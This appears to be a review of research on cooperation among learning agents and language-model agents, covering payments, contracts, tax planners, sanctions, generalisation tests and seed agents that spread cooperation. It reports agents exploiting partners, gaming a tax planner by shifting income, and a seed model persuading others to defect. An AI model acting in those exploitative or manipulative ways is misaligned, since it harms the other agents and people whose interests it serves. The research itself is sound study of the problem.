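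Other shaping methods do less well as groups grow. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) placed shapers among ordinary learners in four games with three to five players. Shaping raised the group's total reward overall, but the benefit shrank as they added players and was weakest in games where a majority had to cooperate. Shapers often raised the total by exploiting the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers, and adding more shapers left the group worse off.

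Reciprocity can still work in a large population if its members interact in pairs. An agent with 1,000 trading partners can stop trading with one cheat and keep trading with the other 999. But it needs to recognise its partners or know their past behaviour, which makes learning harder. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) found that telling agents who their opponents were could hinder cooperation, because a cooperative agent had to learn how to handle many opponents while a defector could benefit from learning to exploit just one. Agents relied less on identity when they had longer records of their opponents' behaviour. Reputation can also help. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that reputation led to more cooperation than LOLA in one ten-agent donation game.

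### Cooperation that pays

In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. Anyone who faces such a strategy earns the most by cooperating fully. An agent that cooperates for this reason isn't altruistic in Clavien and Chapuisat's sense, because it can expect to recover what it gives up.

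This is an advantage for many purposes. Users have less reason to replace an agent that protects their interests, and other self-interested agents have a reason to treat it well. But reciprocity gives an agent no reason to help those who can't repay it or retaliate, such as future generations. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, the public only receives the service that two agents provide, so the agents could reciprocate perfectly with each other and still neglect the public.

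One way to tell the two motives apart is to give an agent a partner that always cooperates, whatever the agent does. A purely self-interested agent should exploit this partner, while one that cares about its partner might not. The agents trained by Piche and colleagues cooperated with such partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. This doesn't show that they cared about their partners, because they had trained only against current and earlier versions of themselves. They may have learned to repay cooperation without ever finding out that some partners keep cooperating after being defected against.

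## Can payments, contracts and sanctions align agents with the group?

Designers can also leave agents' aims alone and change what agents earn for each action. Tewolde recommends this for open platforms because nobody there can ensure that every agent has had moral training, or that the training will hold up under pressure to earn more. Payments and contracts work on selfish agents too, provided someone can observe what the agents do and enforce the terms.

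In the 4-player public goods game, an agent loses 0.6 by contributing a unit, so any payment above 0.6 per contribution makes contributing the better choice, whatever the others do. But an outsider who pays 0.61 to each of four contributors spends 2.44, slightly more than the 2.4 the group gains.

The members could instead pay each other to contribute. Each contribution gives the other three members 0.4 each, so if each of them pays the contributor 0.21, the contributor receives 0.63 and each payer still gains 0.19. When all four contribute, these payments cancel out. However, a member paying alone would have to pay 0.61 for a benefit of 0.4, so at least two must share the cost, and each would rather leave it to the others. In a group of 1,000, at least 625 members would have to help pay for every contribution.

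The threat of a 0.61 fine for keeping a unit gives agents the same incentive as a reward, and nobody pays anything if everyone contributes. Fines are therefore cheaper than rewards when cooperation is common, but more expensive when it is rare.

### Agents that pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that the obvious way to let agents pay each other, adding "give a reward" to their list of actions, works only unreliably. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many games. An ordinary algorithm credits an action only with rewards from the same game, so the payer learns that paying is costly without learning that it later brings a benefit.

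Their method, LIO, gives each agent a second network that decides how much to pay each of the others, depending on what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game, and each receives its own reward plus any payments from others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to raise its own reward in the second game, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

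In the last step, the algorithm calculates how a slightly larger payment would have changed the recipient's learning, and how that change would have affected the payer. LOLA also accounts for other agents' learning, but it can influence that learning only through its moves in the game.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game where one agent earns 10 by leaving through a door. Another agent must pull a lever to open the door and loses 1 for it, so two agents can earn at most 9 in total. Ordinary learners never earned a positive total, while LIO agents came close to 9. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

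Much of this money is created rather than transferred from the payer, though. A payment raises the recipient's reward in full, but the payer's policy isn't trained on a reduced reward, because the cost counts only in training the payment network. A real platform would have to charge someone for these payments.

An agent that can pay others can also use payments to exploit those that can't. When a LIO agent played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself. In this version of the game, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects earns −3, and mutual defection earns each agent −2. A payment just above 1 is therefore enough to buy cooperation, and it leaves the learner hardly better off than under mutual defection. The pair's total from the game was about −3, compared with −2 for two LIO agents, which learned to cooperate.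 Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation.

Payments can also stop working when the stakes change. If every payoff in the public goods game becomes ten times larger, an agent loses 6 by contributing, and a payment of 0.61 is no longer enough to make anyone contribute. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by basing payments on the difference between agents' rewards. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own.

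In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that keeps exploiting a cooperator reports 4, receives a reply of 0 − 4 = −4, and ends up with 0, while the cooperator ends up with 4. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, even if all the payoffs are ten times larger.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE with up to 12 agents and four patterns of changing rewards. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, with brief dips when one pattern brought rewards close to zero. A rival method with fixed payments did about as well while rewards were constant, but cooperation usually declined once rewards changed.

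DRIVE relies on honest reports, so a false reply can penalise an innocent agent. The method also compares rewards and ignores actions, so it could penalise a skilled agent that earns more than its neighbours without harming them.

### A planner that learns what to pay

A central planner avoids the problem of members leaving payments to each other. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained one that observes the players' actions and gives each player a reward or penalty of up to 3 points. The planner's goal is to maximise V, the sum of the players' original rewards. It looks one learning step ahead, and its parameters change in proportion to

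Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV,

where the sum runs over all players, ηᵢ is player i's step size and Vᵢᵖ is what the player expects to receive from the planner. The part in brackets measures how a change in the planner's payments would alter the player's next learning step. The last part, ∇ᵢV, measures how that step would affect the group's total. The planner thus learns to pay for changes in behaviour that help the group. A small extra term discourages it from paying more than it needs to.

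The researchers used three two-player games, each with 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After 4,000 rounds of training, they turned off the planner and let the players learn for another 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation.

| Game | Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff for cooperating alone | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
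| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so the planner had to bring the players to mutual cooperation only once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could still gain by defecting, and cooperation collapsed without the planner.

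The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing defection, and its payments shrank towards zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this penalty kept the players cooperating even though almost nobody incurred it. Whoever funds the planner could see the low payments and wrongly conclude that the penalty is unnecessary.

The planner did worse under realistic restrictions. When it could only move rewards between players, mutual cooperation fell to 91 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69 per cent in Stag Hunt, where the results varied widely between runs. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from sampled games, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61 per cent, and the planner paid out about four times as much per round. It also produced high cooperation among ten players, but these were simple learners whose policy was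 a single probability of cooperating.

### Taxes that agents learn to avoid

Agents with more freedom can look for ways around a planner's rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a simulated economy where agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Agents differ in how much they earn from a house. Each wants money, but values extra money less as it gets richer, and dislikes labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket. The revenue is then split equally among the agents.

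Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem the other is learning to solve. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random taxes first, so that they learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to learn.

In a simple economy where theory provides the best tax, the planner found almost the same tax. In the full economy with four agents, it beat a leading tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8 per cent on a weighted average of the agents' utilities, and by 12 per cent when its goal was equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

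The Saez formula assumes that one agent's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the earnings of the poorest agents.

High earners in the simulation also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. The planner charged its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins. For example, suppose the rate is 50 per cent in that range and 10 per cent on all other income. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 over the two years, but one that earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 78. Agents did not shift income this way under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

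The planner still achieved the highest welfare, since it had trained against agents that used such tricks. But it can't prepare for tricks that the simulation leaves out, such as hiding income or moving abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this general point about the AI Economist and adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on how welfare is measured. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use in real policy, and they could find no intuitive explanation for the tax schedules the planner learned.

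### Contracts

With contracts, agents choose the rules themselves and only need someone to enforce them. Suppose the four players in the public goods game agree that anyone who keeps a unit pays 0.21 to each of the others. A player who keeps a unit now gains 0.6 but pays 0.63, so everyone contributes and nobody has to pay.

An agent would still do best by staying out while the others sign. Three signatories who contribute get 1.2 each, and the outsider gets 2.2. The contract should therefore take effect only if all four sign, because an agent that refuses then gets 1 instead of 1.6. In a group of 1,000, though, a single stubborn or faulty agent could block the agreement.

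Whoever writes the contract may also take most of the gain. For example, one agent could propose that all four contribute and that the other three each pay it 0.59. Those three would each end up with 1.01, slightly more than without a contract, and the proposer with 3.37.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) applies contracts to learning agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some types of contract can ensure that every stable outcome achieves the highest total payoff for the group, but may divide that total very unequally. One-sided promises of payment are not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so later designs require the other players to accept the terms.

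### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other kinds of mechanism, using six language models, most of them from 2025. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a two-player Trust game. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The mechanisms worked as follows:

- Repetition: the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see the last three rounds.
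- Reputation: players met new partners each round and saw their partners' recent record. A fuller version also covered what those partners' earlier partners had done.
- Mediation: players could let a mediator choose for them, under a published plan that depended on how many players did so.
- Contracts: players could agree on payments that depended on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version, and the players voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winner. The table shows average scores, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives results for a simulated population in which better-scoring models become more common over 1,000 steps.

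| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Reputation requires a model to interpret a partner's history and guess what it means for the future. More history made the results worse.

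The group often needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Most models did worse in the Trust game, where they succeeded in 50 to 67 per cent of attempts.

Contracts benefited some models more than others, which the group average hides. In the equal mix, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if all the models had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 and GPT-4o scored 0.450. The payments in a contract add up to zero, so any model that earns more than the cooperative payoff does so at the expense of others.

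The near-perfect scores after selection are encouraging, because selection usually favours defectors in these games. But selection was limited to the same six models, and nobody added a new one designed to exploit the winners. The experiment also enforced every contract perfectly.

### Sanctions and shared rules

Without an outside enforcer, agents have to punish each other. In the experiment with American volunteers described earlier, a player could give up 1 point to take 3 from someone else. At that rate, a punisher in the 4-player game gives up 0.2 points to cancel a free-rider's gain of 0.6. If the free-rider then contributes in the next round, the punisher receives 0.4 points, which is 0.2 more than they gave up.

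In a group of 1,000, cancelling the gain costs the punisher 0.33, and each later contribution returns only 0.0016 to them. Recovering the cost would take 208 rounds, so every agent would prefer someone else to do the punishing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes this second-order free-rider problem as a common difficulty in enforcing social norms.

A shared marker of what is punishable, such as a public list of rules or an object in a simulated world that displays them, can help agents coordinate their sanctions. If all agents consult the same marker, they will punish the same acts and can share the burden of punishing them. They can also learn more quickly which acts to avoid, because punishers no longer send conflicting signals.

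A marker also makes it easier to interpret an agent's record. An agent that learns its partner recently defected may not know whether the partner was being selfish or punishing another defector. In *CoopEval*, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of their decisions under reputation. Tewolde suspects that reputation did badly partly because the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour. Repeating the experiment with a published norm would test this.

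But agents that punish whatever a shared marker forbids will enforce a pointless or harmful rule as readily as a useful one.

### Rules that people vote for

People may reject a rule that works well on selfish agents, so *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) trained a system to find rules that people would vote for. Groups of four people played a public goods game. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players' contributions to a shared pool were multiplied by 1.6, and a rule then determined how to divide the pool.

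Suppose the richest player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The pool grows to 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4, so the richest gets back 3.6 less than it put in. If players instead receive 1.6 times their own contribution, the richest gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each, which removes the reason to free-ride but keeps the inequality. A third rule divides the pool according to the fraction of their own coins each player contributes. It also gives everyone 6.4 here, and under this rule the richest players did not learn to contribute more.

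The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many simulated votes as possible, tested it on new people, and repeated the process with the new data. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use in a further paid game.

The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against the equal split, 61 per cent against payment by contribution, and 55 per cent against payment by share contributed. When inequality was greatest, it had no clear advantage over payment by share contributed. It also won 63 per cent of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

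Like the third rule, the learned rule rewarded players according to the share of their coins they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins, so it both helped poorer players and penalized free-riders.

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mainly the three poorer ones. In games with real people, the richer players, who started with 10 coins, soon stopped contributing. This left everyone worse off, and 57 per cent of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. A planner that will deal with people therefore needs realistic data on how they react. Koster and colleagues warn that a rule trained to win votes could sacrifice a minority.

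### Sharing a resource that can run out

A later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), used total earnings as the goal instead of votes. It gave a planner a pool of 200 units to share among four people each round. The players kept part of what they received and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent. They had to return about 71 per cent to keep the pool stable, and if it ran out, it never recovered.

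The researchers compared the learned planner with three fixed rules, using 40 groups for each. The equal rule gave everyone the same amount, the proportional rule gave more to those who had returned more, and the mixed rule averaged the two. The table shows the percentage of games that lasted all 40 rounds.

| Rule | With at least one player still receiving units | With all four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 |
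| Mixed | 30 | 30 |
| Proportional | 60 | 0 |
| Learned planner | 65 | 55 |

The equal rule let people free-ride until the pool was empty. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on and could never make up for it. The learned planner usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, with less inequality.

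The planner was hard to explain, so the researchers designed a simple rule that imitated it. This rule divides a fraction of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The equal fraction is (pool ÷ 200)²², which is 1 when the pool is full, about a third at 190 units and almost zero at 150. In a first comparison, the rule earned players about as much as the learned planner. A retrained planner later earned them somewhat more, but players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

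Groups that played three games in a row earned more each time under the retrained planner, while those under the proportional rule earned less. This suggests that the planner's success didn't depend on players being unfamiliar with it. But each group had only four members. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a planner can also succeed in a network where each member has its own local pool.

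### Enforcement and what happens without it

These experiments mostly assume that an enforcer sees every action. If a platform catches only one free-rider in 20, the fine has to exceed 12 to deter an agent that gains 0.6 by free-riding. No player in the public goods game has that much, and an agent that can return under a new name might never pay the fine.

Central enforcement has an advantage in large groups. If 1,000 members all pay each other, they make 999,000 payments per round, while a central account needs only 1,000. A contribution adds 0.6 to the total in a group of any size, so enforcement is worth its cost if the authority spends less than 0.6 per member each round. But when one authority sets everyone's payments, agents have more to gain from sending it false reports or gaming its taxes.

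Good behaviour may also end when the incentive does. In *CoopEval*, language models that usually cooperated under contracts mostly defected without them. They read the rules of each game and acted accordingly. A small network that has stopped learning may keep contributing after a fine is removed because it can't detect the change. The players trained by Baumann and colleagues kept learning after the incentive ended, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they went back to defecting.

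Temporary payments are therefore enough only where cooperation, once established, is in each agent's own interest, as in Stag Hunt. Otherwise, the incentive has to be permanent. Before removing an incentive, a designer can test whether the agents still cooperate without it by switching it off in a simulation and letting them keep learning.

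## Does trained cooperation carry over to new partners, new worlds and larger groups?

Switching off an incentive tests whether cooperation survives a change in the rules. Deployed agents will also face new partners, unfamiliar tasks and groups of different sizes. Agents that trained together may have adapted so closely to each other that they can't cooperate with anyone else, and a high training score won't reveal this.

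### Strangers in a familiar world

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. Researchers can train agents for as long as they like in a simulated world such as Cleanup. In the test, the world stays the same, but some of the players are bots that the agents have never met. The agents can't learn any further, and their score is their average reward, excluding what the bots earn.

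Melting Pot varies how many strangers the trained agents meet. In resident tests, the trained agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating despite a few newcomers. In visitor tests, they are the minority and have to fit in. A maker of self-driving cars needs both tests, because it can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. Universalisation tests have no strangers and put copies of one agent in every position, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a different job.

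*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor test with 16 players who plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Four trained agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green one, but the other twelve players are bots that all plant green. The four agents still do best by planting green too.

In the 2021 experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, once on their own rewards and once on a team reward. Overall, agents trained on a team reward did worse among strangers. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best only if the partner also cooperates, two of the three algorithms did about as well in training with either reward. Among strangers, their team-reward versions scored close to random. These agents had only played with cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from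 defectors. Training with varied partners, which helped self-interested agents learn reciprocity, might prevent this.

In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on a team reward learned to do much better than random. In visitor tests, bots also earned more on average beside these agents than beside selfish ones. Agents with a team reward were therefore usually better partners but worse at looking after themselves, which is all the main score measures.

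The 2022 version expanded Melting Pot to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests. Selfish agents again did better overall, but agents with a team reward did best in several social dilemmas, including Stag Hunt. Stag Hunt had been one of their clearest failures a year earlier, so how well a team reward transfers probably depends a lot on the algorithm and the choice of bots.

The scores need careful interpretation. A score of 0 usually matches the performance of an agent that acts at random, and 1 that of a selfish agent trained directly on the test. In the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA, random play is so harmful that every trained agent scores well, although none learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

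### Language-model agents in unfamiliar situations

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a text simulation where agents write what they want to do and another language model decides what happens. The contest had five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

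Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions it answers before acting, so the contest compared agent designs, not training methods. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners.

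The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These abilities are hard to separate, though, because four of the five situations involved persuasion.

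Changing the partners also changed the agents' ranking. The agent rated highest when partnered with the organisers' own characters came last in a final between five leading agents and the baseline, behind the baseline itself. The agent previously in fourth place won. The ratings were close and the final had only six entrants, so some of the change in ranking is probably due to chance.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting, meaning designs too closely fitted to the practice material, may explain part of the low scores. The results are weak evidence of how well current models would do, since Gemma 2 was small even for 2024, but they show how much an agent's apparent skill can depend on familiar scenarios and partners.

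### From groups of 4 to groups of 64

Most experiments with language models use small groups, partly because every decision requires running the model again. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided these repeated runs by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The programs could then play each other in groups of up to 256.

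Three models wrote the strategies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, a model wrote 512 strategies under collective instructions, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 under selfish ones, with words such as "opportunistic". Players stayed anonymous, and after each of the 20 rounds they learned only how many others had cooperated. They played three games:

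- A public goods game with a multiplier of 2.
- A collective-risk game in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Players who keep their unit have 1 more, whatever happens.
- A shared resource that regrows fully if everyone harvests with restraint. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, it is gone for good.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an agent that used one of the models and one type of instruction. After every four games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen other user and copied that user's model and instructions with probability

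1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's lead on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. A lead of 0.2 gives a probability of 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for equal results, so success had only a mild influence. Over 2,000 generations, however, mild influences add up. A few users also switched at random, which would keep about half of them on collective instructions if the instructions made no difference to payoffs.

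The table shows the percentage of users with collective instructions at the end, and group welfare on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 11 | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 9 | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56 | 19 | 91 | 15 |

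Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users are collective, an agent in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance of having three collective partners. All-collective groups do very well, which encourages others to copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance of having 63 collective partners is about one in nine quintillion. Nearly every large group therefore contains a similar mix of collective and selfish agents, and within any mix the selfish agents tend to earn more.

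Lucky groupings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results hardly changed when agents played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averaged out more of the luck. A collective agent must therefore also gain something on average, probably by influencing its partners. For example, if its three partners in the public goods game stop contributing for good once someone free-rides, an agent earns 40 over the 20 rounds by always contributing and only 21.5 by always keeping its unit.

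In a group of 64, as in any large pool, one agent hardly ever changes what the others do, which makes reciprocity difficult. Each member can therefore gain 0.97 a round by free-riding, and selfish instructions spread.

Collective instructions did badly in the collective-risk game even in groups of 4. Two contributors are enough in a group that size, but agents with collective instructions often kept contributing when enough others already had. A selfish agent that joins three of them earns 3 while they earn 2, and its free-riding doesn't harm the group. That also explains why welfare stayed fairly high with so few collective users.

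The high welfare in the shared-resource game came as much from one model, Gemini, as from the instructions. Gemini's strategies made up 84 per cent of the final population in groups of 4, split almost evenly between collective and selfish, and even the selfish ones harvested with restraint in small groups. When the researchers made success count for more, the share of collective users fell to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose to 94. But Gemini's restraint did not carry over to larger groups, and welfare reached only 50 in groups of 64 made up entirely of its collective strategies.

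Nobody trained these models to cooperate, and the strategies could not communicate or single out a defector. The results are therefore a reason to worry about anonymous crowds of agents, but they may not hold for every large group. They still matter for training because users who copy successful agents favor successful behavior in the same way as an algorithm that reinforces successful actions.

### One trained agent among untrained ones

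A developer can rarely train every agent in a large group, so it would help if cooperation spread from a few trained agents to the rest. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* with "seed" agents trained on the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Before each of ten rounds, team members discuss what to do and then vote. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much as the rest, which makes defecting more tempting.

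The researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, play 10,000 games and write out its reasoning and its arguments to teammates. They kept the examples in which it chose to cooperate, whatever the other team had done, and defended that choice by appealing to everyone's welfare. They removed those in which it reasoned about retaliation. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to imitate the remaining examples. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B never received a reward for the group's results.

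In scenarios with new stories but the same payoffs, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and teams of five seeds reached 95.6 per cent. The single-seed result is the best evidence of influence, because three or more seeds can outvote their teammates. When a single seed could state its vote but give no arguments, cooperation was only 38 per cent, so about two-thirds of its effect depended on its arguments. Training the same model on general reasoning problems had little effect, and teams of five such agents cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds.

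The seeds' training also carried over to Sugarscape, a very different simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Most need much more of one than of the other, so they have to trade in pairs, and either side can break its promise. Without further training, agents with this training completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained agents. In the trained population, 85 per cent avoided starvation, compared with 13 per cent in the untrained one.

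Those figures compare a population of 100 trained agents with one of 100 untrained agents, both instructed to exploit others. They show that the training carried over to a new world and withstood the hostile instructions, but not that cooperation spread to other agents.

Hsing and colleagues ran a separate test in Sugarscape of whether cooperation spreads. They added trained agents with altruistic instructions to a population of untrained agents with neutral instructions. The table shows the percentage of trades that succeeded.

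| Share of trained agents | Trained with untrained | Untrained with each other | Untrained with each other, late in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 76.1 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

Untrained agents traded well with trained ones, but for most of the simulation they treated other untrained agents much as before. Trades between untrained agents clearly improved only when half the population was trained, and only late in the simulation. Many agents had starved by then, so some of the improvement may be due to which agents survived.

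*Alignment Propagation*, a short account of the same research by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reports that 20 per cent of agents needed to be seeds in group discussions and about 50 per cent in pairwise trade. Larger teams were easier to influence, perhaps because one seed's argument in a discussion reaches the whole team at once. A single seed raised cooperation to between 98 and 100 per cent in teams of 10 and 15, although each figure comes from only five games. Large groups may therefore be easier to persuade when everyone hears the same discussion, even though free-riding is more tempting in an anonymous crowd.

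In a public goods game without a vote, four seeds raised the untrained agents' contributions from 58.5 to 73.4 per cent. Persuasion can also spread defection. When the researchers placed a seed trained to argue for defection among untrained Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

It is less clear what the untrained agents retained. After the researchers replaced a team's three seeds with untrained agents, cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent, still far above the usual level. But the agents could see the result of the previous round, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern. Nobody tested whether agents that had met a seed would cooperate in a new game without it. The untrained agents' networks did not change, so any influence could last only as long as the text or memories that carried it. The experiments also do not show how seeds would fare against agents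 that try to deceive them, which matters because the training examples left out retaliation.

### Do cooperative models respond to what is at stake?

An agent may cooperate in many settings because it has learned a simple formula, such as "pay your share". *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a collective-risk game designed to detect this. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

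Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves them with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). The two amounts are equal at p = 0.5. Below that, the group does best by contributing nothing, and above it, by reaching the target exactly. At p = 0, there is no disaster to prevent and contributed units disappear, so neither self-interest nor concern for the group is a reason to contribute.

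The researchers tested five commercial models in groups of identical copies. In the ordinary prompt, they called the pool a climate account and told the group it must reach the target. In another version, they used neutral language and added that the player cared only about its own final payoff. The table shows the average contribution per player, in units.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
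|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the ordinary prompt, four of the five models gave about as much when there was no risk as when there was some. Neutral language alone changed little, so the prompt's moral tone wasn't the main cause. Stating the player's goal did change behaviour at zero risk, so most of the models could recognise a pointless contribution once they had a clear goal.

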